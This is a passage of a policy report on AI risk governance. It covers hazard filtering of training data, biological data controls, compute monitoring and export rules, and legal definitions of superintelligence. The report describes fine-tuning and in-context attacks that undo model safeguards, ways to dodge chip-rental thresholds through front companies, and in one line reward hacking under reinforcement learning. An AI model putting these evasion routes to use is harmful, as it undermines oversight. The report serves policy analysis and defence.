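In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on the same text after filtering. To define the hazard without handling truly dangerous information, they used 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. The public multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio covers the same subjects.

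A language model listed key terms from these documents, and simple software searched the whole training set for them. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of the terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, then scored the rest by how likely each was to concern the target subjects. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Classifying a document takes the same amount of computation however large the final model is, so the figure would be about 0.08% for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text.

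The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the keywords flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents. A milder version used the classifier in the last stage of training and removed 4.96% of that stage's documents, compared with 9.36% for keywords alone. The classifier cleared nearly half of the documents the keywords flagged, which gives some idea of how much harmless text a keyword filter removes.

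Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on some text twice to reach the same total. Always picking the longest of the four answers on WMDP-Bio would get 46% right, so before testing the models, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second, harder test, the model rated each answer separately and could not compare them.

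On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, they did worse than the unfiltered model, although a rival method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous topics, lowered scores further. The researchers found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

Filtering's biggest advantage was that it was hard to undo. A few hundred steps of further training usually remove safeguards that developers add to an open-weight model after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still showed substantial resistance. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

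The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so the need for computing power will not stop anyone. O'Brien and colleagues think a lack of good training text might stop attackers, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. That expense would deter an amateur, but probably not a government or a well-funded group.

### Filtering hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried something similar on a far larger model, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot had reason to worry about hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks when the British and American government AI institutes tested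 it.

Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model got steadily better at hacking as post-training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the ability to security-related text in a middle stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, then removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

The company measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the attacker chooses. The scores below come from Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) and ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

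| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data cut the new model's improvement over its predecessor by about a sixth, from 57 points to 48. The released model fails twice as often as the unfiltered one (19% of tasks against 9.5%), but this offers little protection against an attacker who can choose among many targets.

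Moonshot's modest goal was that its open weights would not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. By that standard it succeeded, since K3.1 Pro scores 74.7 on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit writing, while three leading American models score between 83 and 100.

Other Chinese companies have become more cautious too. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. Safety may not have been their only motive, since China's government had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

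### Why biology and hacking came out differently

A laboratory finding about a virus may appear in only a few papers, and a model that isn't trained on them is unlikely to work it out. Hacking relies much more on general skill. A programmer who can read unfamiliar code, run it, find the error and try again already has most of what an attacker needs, and Moonshot's model was trained to do all of this on ordinary coding tasks.

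O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish between knowledge and tendencies. When other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data, their models sometimes became easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general behaviour such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes.

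The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle the matter. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training and tested small models on factual questions. Moonshot built on K3, which was already pretrained, and tested a model 400 times larger on a practical task. Filtering security material from the start might have limited K3.1 Pro more, and a much larger model than O'Brien's might work out some of the missing biology from the remaining data.

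Results from specialised biology models also give some support to filtering. ESM3, a protein model, did substantially worse on virus-related tasks when trained without viral proteins. Evo 2, a DNA model, showed a similar drop when its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

Moonshot filtered Kimi's training data and stopped rewarding hacking, which is roughly what the first two parts of clause 13(4) of the British bill require, but the model's score still more than doubled. The bill would probably count this as a material improvement, because it compares a system's ability with what it was before, not with what competitors have released. Only the third part of the clause, on abilities that carry over, addresses the cause. But the ability that carries over to hacking is programming, which is one of the main things companies sell,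 so limiting it may not meet the bill's requirement that precautions be proportionate.

Manipulation and making money are likely to be even harder to filter. Novels, advertisements and office emails all contain persuasion, and a developer could hardly remove them and still have a useful language model. Filtering is therefore well suited only to knowledge about weapons, which is part of one of the bill's four skills.

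### Restricting access to biological data

A filter only protects models whose developers choose to use it. Some biologists therefore want to restrict the most dangerous data itself. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the risks of genetic engineering, according to Crook and Pannu (2026).

Crook and Pannu sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. A dataset's level depends on what an AI model could learn to do with it, such as predicting which changes would make a pandemic virus spread more easily. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2026) proposes access controls that get stricter at each level but would leave almost all biological data open. The restrictions would mainly cover new data on viruses, especially measurements of how genetic changes alter what a virus does.

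The UK's OpenSAFELY already lets medical researchers analyse patient records without taking copies away. An approved developer could similarly train a model on dangerous material inside a secure facility, although the weights would still contain some of what the model had learned.

Bloomfield and colleagues want governments, research funders and other organisations to impose the limits. In the podcast episode *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, Pannu and Bloomfield discuss doing this in the United States through conditions on National Institutes of Health grants or through a mandatory federal regime. Grant conditions would probably be quicker, but they would bind only scientists who take the money. A federal law could also cover private laboratories. Neither would bind laboratories abroad, but most of the data in the highest levels comes from the United States.

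Pannu says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data is dangerous, so for now developers have to guess, and some leave out viral data on their own initiative. Other people can then fine-tune the finished models on whatever is still online. New restrictions don't affect data that people have already downloaded, so their value depends on how much more dangerous future datasets will be. BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls* supports such restrictions but notes that nobody is doing the experiments needed to confirm that they would gain meaningful time.

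It is also unclear how much data to restrict. Yassif, of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), asks whether controls on data about human pathogens would be enough or would have to extend to other biological data. Wider controls would leave fewer gaps but hinder more research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the case of a new outbreak, when scientists everywhere need data on a dangerous virus within days. Any workable system would need a fast exception for emergencies and someone with the authority to grant it.

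### Costs of filtering and ways around it

The same knowledge often has both good and bad uses. A model that knows little virology is less useful to a terrorist, but also to a vaccine researcher. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the loss to researchers. They tested the models on school and college biology, but left virology and medical genomics out of their tests of harmless knowledge because these subjects overlap so much with the material they were trying to remove.

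They suggest that a company whose model stays on its own servers could keep the removed material in a separate database and let the model use it only when responding to trusted users. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes something similar for specialised biology software, with access based on the tool's risk and checks on who the user is. Neither approach works for open-weight models, because the developer cannot control who uses them.

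A model can use information that it reads during a conversation, which makes a trusted user's database useful but also makes filtering easy to get around. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

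O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is a fair point about a single fact in a single abstract, but it is weaker for AI agents that can search thousands of papers and combine what they find, which most people could not do alone. Filtering therefore works best on information that is also hard to find online, so its effectiveness depends partly on the access controls that Bloomfield and colleagues propose.

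In computer security, defenders need nearly the same skills as attackers, because a company has to find the flaws in its software before it can fix them. Moonshot argues that open models help teams check old programs that rarely get a security review. The more effectively filtering removes these skills from an open model, the less the model can help those teams. Companies with closed models can avoid this trade-off by choosing their users. Anthropic, for example, kept its Mythos Preview model from general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive work.

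A regulator would also have to verify that a developer had used its filter. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had publicly mentioned filtering, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how well the filter worked. Spot checks of the training records could miss a few dangerous papers.

If the regulator has the weights, it can test the model instead, for example by fine-tuning it on hazardous text and measuring how fast its scores rise. A model that has already learned the subject should recover it quickly, so a slow rise would be good evidence that the model lacks that knowledge, whatever the developer had done to its data. But attack tests give only a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because a better attack might reveal more.

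### Keeping the list of removed sources secret

Filtering creates a conflict with disclosure. The safety researcher in the earlier example wants to know whether a company removed virology papers from its training data, and the most convincing answer would be a list of everything it removed. But that list would also show someone planning an attack what to read, as would a list of the dangerous sources the company kept.

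For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents they had filtered out. But they published their filtering code, and most of their training text came from a public dataset, so a skilled person could probably reconstruct much of the filtered material. A company that filters its own private data could more easily keep the removed documents secret, but outsiders would then have to trust the company's claim that the filter works well.

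One compromise is to give the list only to a regulator. Under the British bill, inspectors could examine a developer's data and test its models, and the government could use what it learned only to carry out or enforce the act. The regulator could then tell the public whether the filter was adequate, but spies would have another copy of the list to target.

Developers could safely publish more than they do now. The general subjects they filtered, the share of documents they removed and the model's test scores with and without filtering would help safety researchers and give attackers very little. Moonshot has already published such a comparison, and Maier suggests asking other companies for the same. But someone has to train an unfiltered model to get the score without filtering. Moonshot's unfiltered model solved 90.5% of the company's hacking tasks, and thieves could have stolen it. Developers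 could run the comparison on small models, as O'Brien and colleagues did, but the results might not hold for the large models they release.

Tiered access would ease the conflict for new data. If only approved researchers can download a dataset, a company can name it in a public summary without helping anyone else get it. For papers already on the open web, confidential disclosure is probably the best option.

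## Monitoring computing power to find large training runs

A regulator can inspect a company's training data only if it knows the company is training a model. Most proposals for detecting training runs begin with computing power, because a large run needs thousands of specialised chips that few factories can make. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Such data centres may be hard to detect, and companies are learning to train one model across many sites, so finding one large building may not be enough.

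In one approach, an authority would first locate existing chips through declarations and inspections, then track them along with new ones leaving the factories. Export controls make this easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to agree to monitoring.

### How many chips a run needs

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The size of a run is then

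operations = chips × 4 × 10^14 × seconds

Sixteen chips, which fit in two ordinary AI servers, would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. Performing 10^25 operations in 90 days would require about 3,200 chips. The power figures below use Epoch AI's allowances for servers and cooling.

| Size of run | H100s needed for 90 days | H100s needed for a year | Power draw of the 90-day run |
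|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3 | 1 | 4 kilowatts |
| 10^23 | 32 | 8 | 44 kilowatts |
| 10^24 | 320 | 80 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 790 | 4.4 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 7,900 | 44 megawatts |

An authority could realistically track everyone with enough chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run. At $25,000 each, the 3,200 chips required would cost $80 million, and few organisations spend that much on AI hardware. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would take much more work to monitor, because many universities and ordinary companies can afford 320 chips. At 10^22 FLOP, the authority would have to monitor almost everyone who owns an AI server.

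Monitoring would also need to track how long each customer used its chips. A rule that covered only customers with 3,200 chips would miss a company that trained more slowly, running 790 chips for a year. One draft treaty pairs a limit of 16 chips with a limit of 10^24 operations, which 16 chips would take five years to reach.

### Who knows where the chips are

A chip designer such as Nvidia has its chips made at a factory and sells them to server makers, who sell servers to data centre operators. The operators use the chips themselves or rent them out, sometimes through an intermediary. Each seller knows its own buyer, but usually only the data centre operator knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and even the operator may not know what the customer computed.

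Developers can also report large runs themselves. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

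| Method | Status |
|---|---|
| Developers' reports of large runs | In force in the EU |
| Export records and customer checks | In force in the US for certain countries and customers |
| National register of suppliers and their customers | Proposed in the UK bill |
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Possible with existing equipment, if they can get in |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Prototypes, tested on small models |
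| Limits on data leaving a group of chips | Proposed; needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Location checks by the chip itself | Proposed; needs chips that are harder to tamper with |
| Secure processor that restricts each chip | Proposed; years of development |

### The US remote-access rule

American rules restrict sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, reminded exporters that the restrictions apply wherever a Chinese company's offices are. But Chinese companies could apparently still rent the same chips from data centres abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips partly for this reason, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

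The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts these rentals. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

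The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. A Chinese company that stayed just below the threshold could therefore complete a training run of about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, or 9.5 × 10^24 in a year, if its chips ran at 40% of peak speed.

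Suppose an American company wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Norway. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the company should obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the company must resolve the problem before shipping. Remaining ignorant does not protect the company, because "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out.

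If the data centre plans to rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, the exporter needs a licence. If the subsidiary becomes a customer a year after delivery, the data centre itself needs a licence, even though the chips have already left the United States. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence regardless of who the data centre's customers are, because the US government sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert the chips. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, which form a partial register of chips. The reports list the product, quantity, processing power, destination and parties for each sale.

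The rule has a gap when a customer uses several suppliers. Capacity at different data centres is counted together only if the centres are linked, meaning they share computing resources or workloads. A company that used front companies to rent 740 chips at each of five data centres would have 3,700 chips, enough for 10^25 operations in 78 days. If it used them all for one run, the centres would arguably be linked, but the operators might not know.

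The rule may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise cloud companies that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, and that it had supported a bill in Congress to extend its powers. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rules prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies all along.

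The rule's main limitation for monitoring dangerous AI is that it depends on a customer's nationality, not on what the customer is training. An American company could train a model on 100,000 chips in the United States without reporting anything under the rule. But the rule requires exporters and data centres around the world to find out who is behind a large customer, and any broader monitoring system would also need that information.

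### Clause 12 of the UK bill

ControlAI's bill would require suppliers to report on computing power within the UK, whatever the customer's nationality. The home secretary could designate as a regulated provider anyone who produces, supplies, distributes, controls or makes available computing power, giving priority to those with a large share of the national total. The government would publish the list of providers and review it every year.

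Each regulated provider would keep a register of its customers' identities, the amount of compute each received, and its purpose "so far as is known". The home secretary could see the register on request. The provider would also regularly report its total capacity, the share that went to each large customer, and any important changes. Regulations would set how often reports are due and what share makes a customer large.

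Any supplier, designated or not, would also have to report a customer that it knows or suspects is using its compute for an offence under the bill. Breaching these duties without a reasonable excuse would lead to a civil penalty. Anyone who gave false information or destroyed records to conceal something would face up to two years in prison.

The returns would be a poor guide to how much computing power a customer uses, because they depend on the customer's share of one provider's capacity. If the regulations set the share at 5%, a provider with 100,000 chips would not have to list a customer using 4,900 of them, enough to perform 10^25 operations in 59 days. But a provider with 200 chips would have to list anyone using more than 10. A customer could also stay below 5% by using several providers. The home secretary could find both kinds of customer by requesting the registers and adding them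 up, but only if someone thought to do this. A fixed number of chip-hours per customer, added up across providers, would be a better trigger for a report.

A developer with its own data centre would count as a provider because it controls compute. But its register would list the people it makes compute available to, and it is unclear whether that includes its own research teams. If it does not, the developers most likely to build a superintelligent system could submit little more than their total capacity. The bill also does not require providers to ask customers what they are using the compute for, so the "purpose" entry could be blank or as vague as "machine learning".

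### Telling training from everyday use

A register shows who has enough chips for a large training run, but the owners may be using those chips to serve customers instead. Training and serving usually look different. During pretraining, thousands of chips run at high power for weeks and constantly exchange corrections to the model. Chips that answer users' questions work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls during the day.

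An inspector could try to tell training apart from ordinary use by power consumption alone, but Scher and Thiergart think this will probably be difficult when the operator is a government determined to cheat. It might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, since they could then record what each kind of work looks like on those machines. Even then, reinforcement learning would look much like ordinary use.

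A data centre could instead keep a log of its work, let inspectors check samples of it, and show that the unaccounted-for chip time is too short for a forbidden run. A centre with 10,000 H100s has 900,000 chip-days in a 90-day period. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 290,000 chip-days, so the operator can rule out such a run by accounting for just over two-thirds of the centre's chip time. To rule out a run of 10^24 operations, it must account for 97%.

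Errors also add up across sites. If inspectors can only just rule out a 10^24 run at each of ten data centres, the ten together could have enough unexplained computing time for a 10^25 run. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government breaking an international limit would train covertly and might spread the work over many sites, so inspectors may need to watch even fairly small ones.

They are more optimistic about limiting the connections between chips. In one example, groups of 128 chips can exchange data quickly within the group but only very slowly with the outside. Training a 70-billion-parameter model across several groups would mean exchanging about 140 gigabytes of corrections at a time. At one megabyte a second, each exchange would take 39 hours. The same connection could carry 250,000 tokens of text a second, which is ample for serving customers. Enforcing the limit would require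 physical inspection but no access to the company's code.

However, the limit would not stop training within a single group. At the usual speed, 128 chips perform 10^23 operations in about 23 days. Training methods that exchange corrections less often would weaken the limit further.

### Location checks and restrictions on chips

Inspectors can check where chips are by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments allowed the visits.

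A chip could also help prove its own location. Several servers in known places would each send it a message, which it would sign with a secret key and return. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer. The check fails if someone extracts the key, since another machine could then answer from anywhere. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, so the authority would need a rule for chips that stop replying.

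Location checks do not show what a chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a tamper-proof processor beside the chip that could compare the chip's memory with the work its owner declared. The processor could also control which other chips the chip connects to, which would stop a customer from joining small permitted groups into a large forbidden one. However, millions of chips already in use lack this hardware.

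### How better algorithms weaken compute thresholds

All these methods assume that a dangerous model takes a large amount of compute to train. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take

10^25 ÷ 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^23

two years from now. It would need about 90 chips for 90 days instead of 3,200, and one of the 128-chip groups behind a slow connection could train it in nine weeks. After three years, 15 chips would be enough for a 90-day run.

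This calculation probably overstates how quickly a small group could catch up, because leading companies keep many of their best methods secret. But a group that starts from an open-weight model avoids most of the cost of pretraining.

In December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that more efficient training is already weakening the thresholds in American law. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, all use 10^26 operations to define the models they cover, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall outside those definitions.

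They may still cover its most powerful ones. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) started a discussion on the forum LessWrong, where Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" does not rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more. That is an informed guess, since Anthropic has not published figures for each model. backslashN thought the news was bad for any international agreement that relies on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, which nobody knows.

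Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. It expects this change to affect it more than most competitors because it believes its training is more efficient. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of progress.

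Companies also improve their models after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were similarly close in loss but scored 127 and 149, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). A law can deal with this by counting the compute from all training, as SB 53 does by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But no training threshold counts the compute a company uses to let a finished model reason for longer or to run thousands of copies at once.

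A limit on chips covers this because it applies to everything the chips do. The 750-chip threshold in the US remote-access rule is more robust in this respect than the 10^26-operation threshold in SB 53, although better algorithms weaken both.

### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

A legislature could lower the threshold every year to keep pace with gains in training efficiency. Starting from 10^25 operations, the level at which the Sanders–Casar bill would pause training, the threshold would fall to 2.8 × 10^23 after two years and 4.6 × 10^22 after three. By then it would cover a 90-day run on 15 chips, far too few to track. A falling threshold would be useful for perhaps two or three years, or longer if progress slowed.

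OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes measuring the model instead of the computing power used to train it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends comparing models by how well they predict unseen text after pretraining. On the company's main test, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and its newer models are below 0.8 (lower is better). Companies could agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. Unlike an operation count, this measure accounts for better algorithms. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, called it "directionally much better than just compute" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

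Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is useful for forecasting a model's capabilities, but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and a worse capability score, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Such a limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to seek high scores in ways their developers did not intend. Companies also measure loss on different texts, which would be a problem for a regulator.

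Kaplan would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and independent auditors working inside the company. Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, but a company can run them only once it has a model to test, and a regulator can demand them only if it knows the model exists.

Legislators could also set thresholds based on a company's finances or its total computing budget. SB 53 already reserves some duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such thresholds would not go out of date when training gets cheaper, because large companies tend to spend the savings on more research. But they would miss small, secretive groups, which become more of a concern as training gets more efficient.

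The evidence for monitoring total research compute concerns Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research.

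Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experiments deserve more of the credit. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to give them more chips. He uses a model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, halving a company's research compute while its labour stayed the same would slow progress by about 27%. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's 80%, and that this favours rules that restrict research compute. The exponents are assumptions, so the 27% is rough. But the argument is a good reason to record all of a developer's compute, since a thousand small experiments could each fall below any threshold for a single run.

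The best argument for compute monitoring is that a regulator can use it to decide which developers to examine, and then use other tests to find out which models are dangerous. The compute threshold can then be fairly crude, as long as it is low enough to catch every serious developer. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations is a problem only if the law treats being below the threshold as proof of safety. This argument works well for large companies, whose chips are easy to count, but not for a group that can build a dangerous model on a few dozen chips.

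### Privacy and commercial secrecy

If a customer register shows that a drug company has suddenly rented 5,000 chips, a competitor could guess that the company has started a major project. Developers generally keep their training compute secret for similar reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figure would hurt the company competitively, but thought the matter too important to keep secret.

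The UK bill's limits on how the government may use what it learns apply here too. But the returns cover only large customers, while the registers have no minimum size. A student who rented one chip for an afternoon would be listed in a provider's register with their stated purpose, even though one chip would take more than 30 years to reach 3.8 × 10^23 operations. Exempting customers who use less than, say, 10,000 chip-hours a year would remove most small users from the registers at little risk, because that is only 1.4 × 10^22 operations.

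For developers, the conflict is harder to avoid because the most useful facts are often the most sensitive. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to its internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. A regulator could similarly keep each company's chip use confidential and publish totals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute among activities and have outside evaluators verify the figures. That would reveal much less to competitors than publishing the size and timing of each run.

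## How bans define the systems they forbid

An authority that finds a large training run must still decide whether the law forbids the resulting model. Existing and proposed laws define the AI they restrict in four ways. The EU and Texas ban AI for certain purposes or outputs. The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban AI that surpasses people, and would pause work on models trained with at least 10^25 operations. ControlAI's British bill would ban AI that could overpower the state.

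### Bans by purpose or output

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, including scoring people on their social behaviour, scraping photographs indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Since December 2026 it has also prohibited AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The article's ban on manipulation applies to harmful techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a company can break it without intending to distort anyone's behaviour.

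Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, depends much more on intent. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, violence or crime. A developer that never intended its chatbot to talk a user into suicide would not have broken this rule if that happened, even if it had tested the chatbot badly.

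Officials can enforce bans like these by reading a model's advertising and trying it out, without knowing much about how it works. But neither law limits how capable a system may be. A model that could take over every computer network in Europe would be legal under Article 5 as long as nobody sold or used it for a listed practice.

### AI that surpasses people

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month with a narrower definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they published with the announcement, defined superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains". Their release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal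 Agency*, defined it as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

The change can determine whether a model is banned. Suppose a regulator lists 20 kinds of mental work, and a model beats people at eight, equals them at seven and does worse at five. The earlier wording would ban the model because it matches or exceeds people at 15 of the 20, which is surely a broad range. The later wording would not, because the model exceeds people at only eight.

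OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning. If Brockman was right, the earlier wording would have banned a product already on sale. The summary also gave a new federal agency the job of supervising the destruction of any superintelligence. The later wording more clearly targets systems that do not exist yet.

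The definition still leaves open which humans to compare the AI with. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement specified AI that outperforms all humans, which means beating the best mathematician at mathematics and the best lawyer at law. "Human cognitive performance" could also mean the performance of a typical adult, which today's leading models may already exceed in most domains testable through a keyboard. The choice of comparison could therefore matter more than the change from "match" to "exceed".

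A system can also count as superintelligent under the American bill without surpassing people in most domains. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the definition includes any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' releases give overthrowing the federal government as an example. The summary of 3 September also mentioned "undermining" the government, which might have covered a system that spreads effective propaganda, but the release of 23 September left that word out.

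Unlike the earlier summary, that release also does not mention systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. This omission matters most for open-weight models.

An older American bill, Hawley–Blumenthal (S. 2938), defines superintelligence more narrowly in one respect. According to Congress Docket's summary, a system must be able to operate autonomously for long periods as well as outperform people. A model that only answered questions would probably fall outside the definition, however well it answered them.

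The meaning of "superintelligence" has become less clear in Washington. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump announced in September that government documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Officials may soon use the term for ordinary software that the Sanders-Casar bill would not ban.

The Standard reports that Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later. Both were still in committee in November. Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, which improves the bills' prospects. However, bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them in 2027. Trump also told the United Nations that his government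 would "only encourage superintelligence".

### The pause at 10^25 operations

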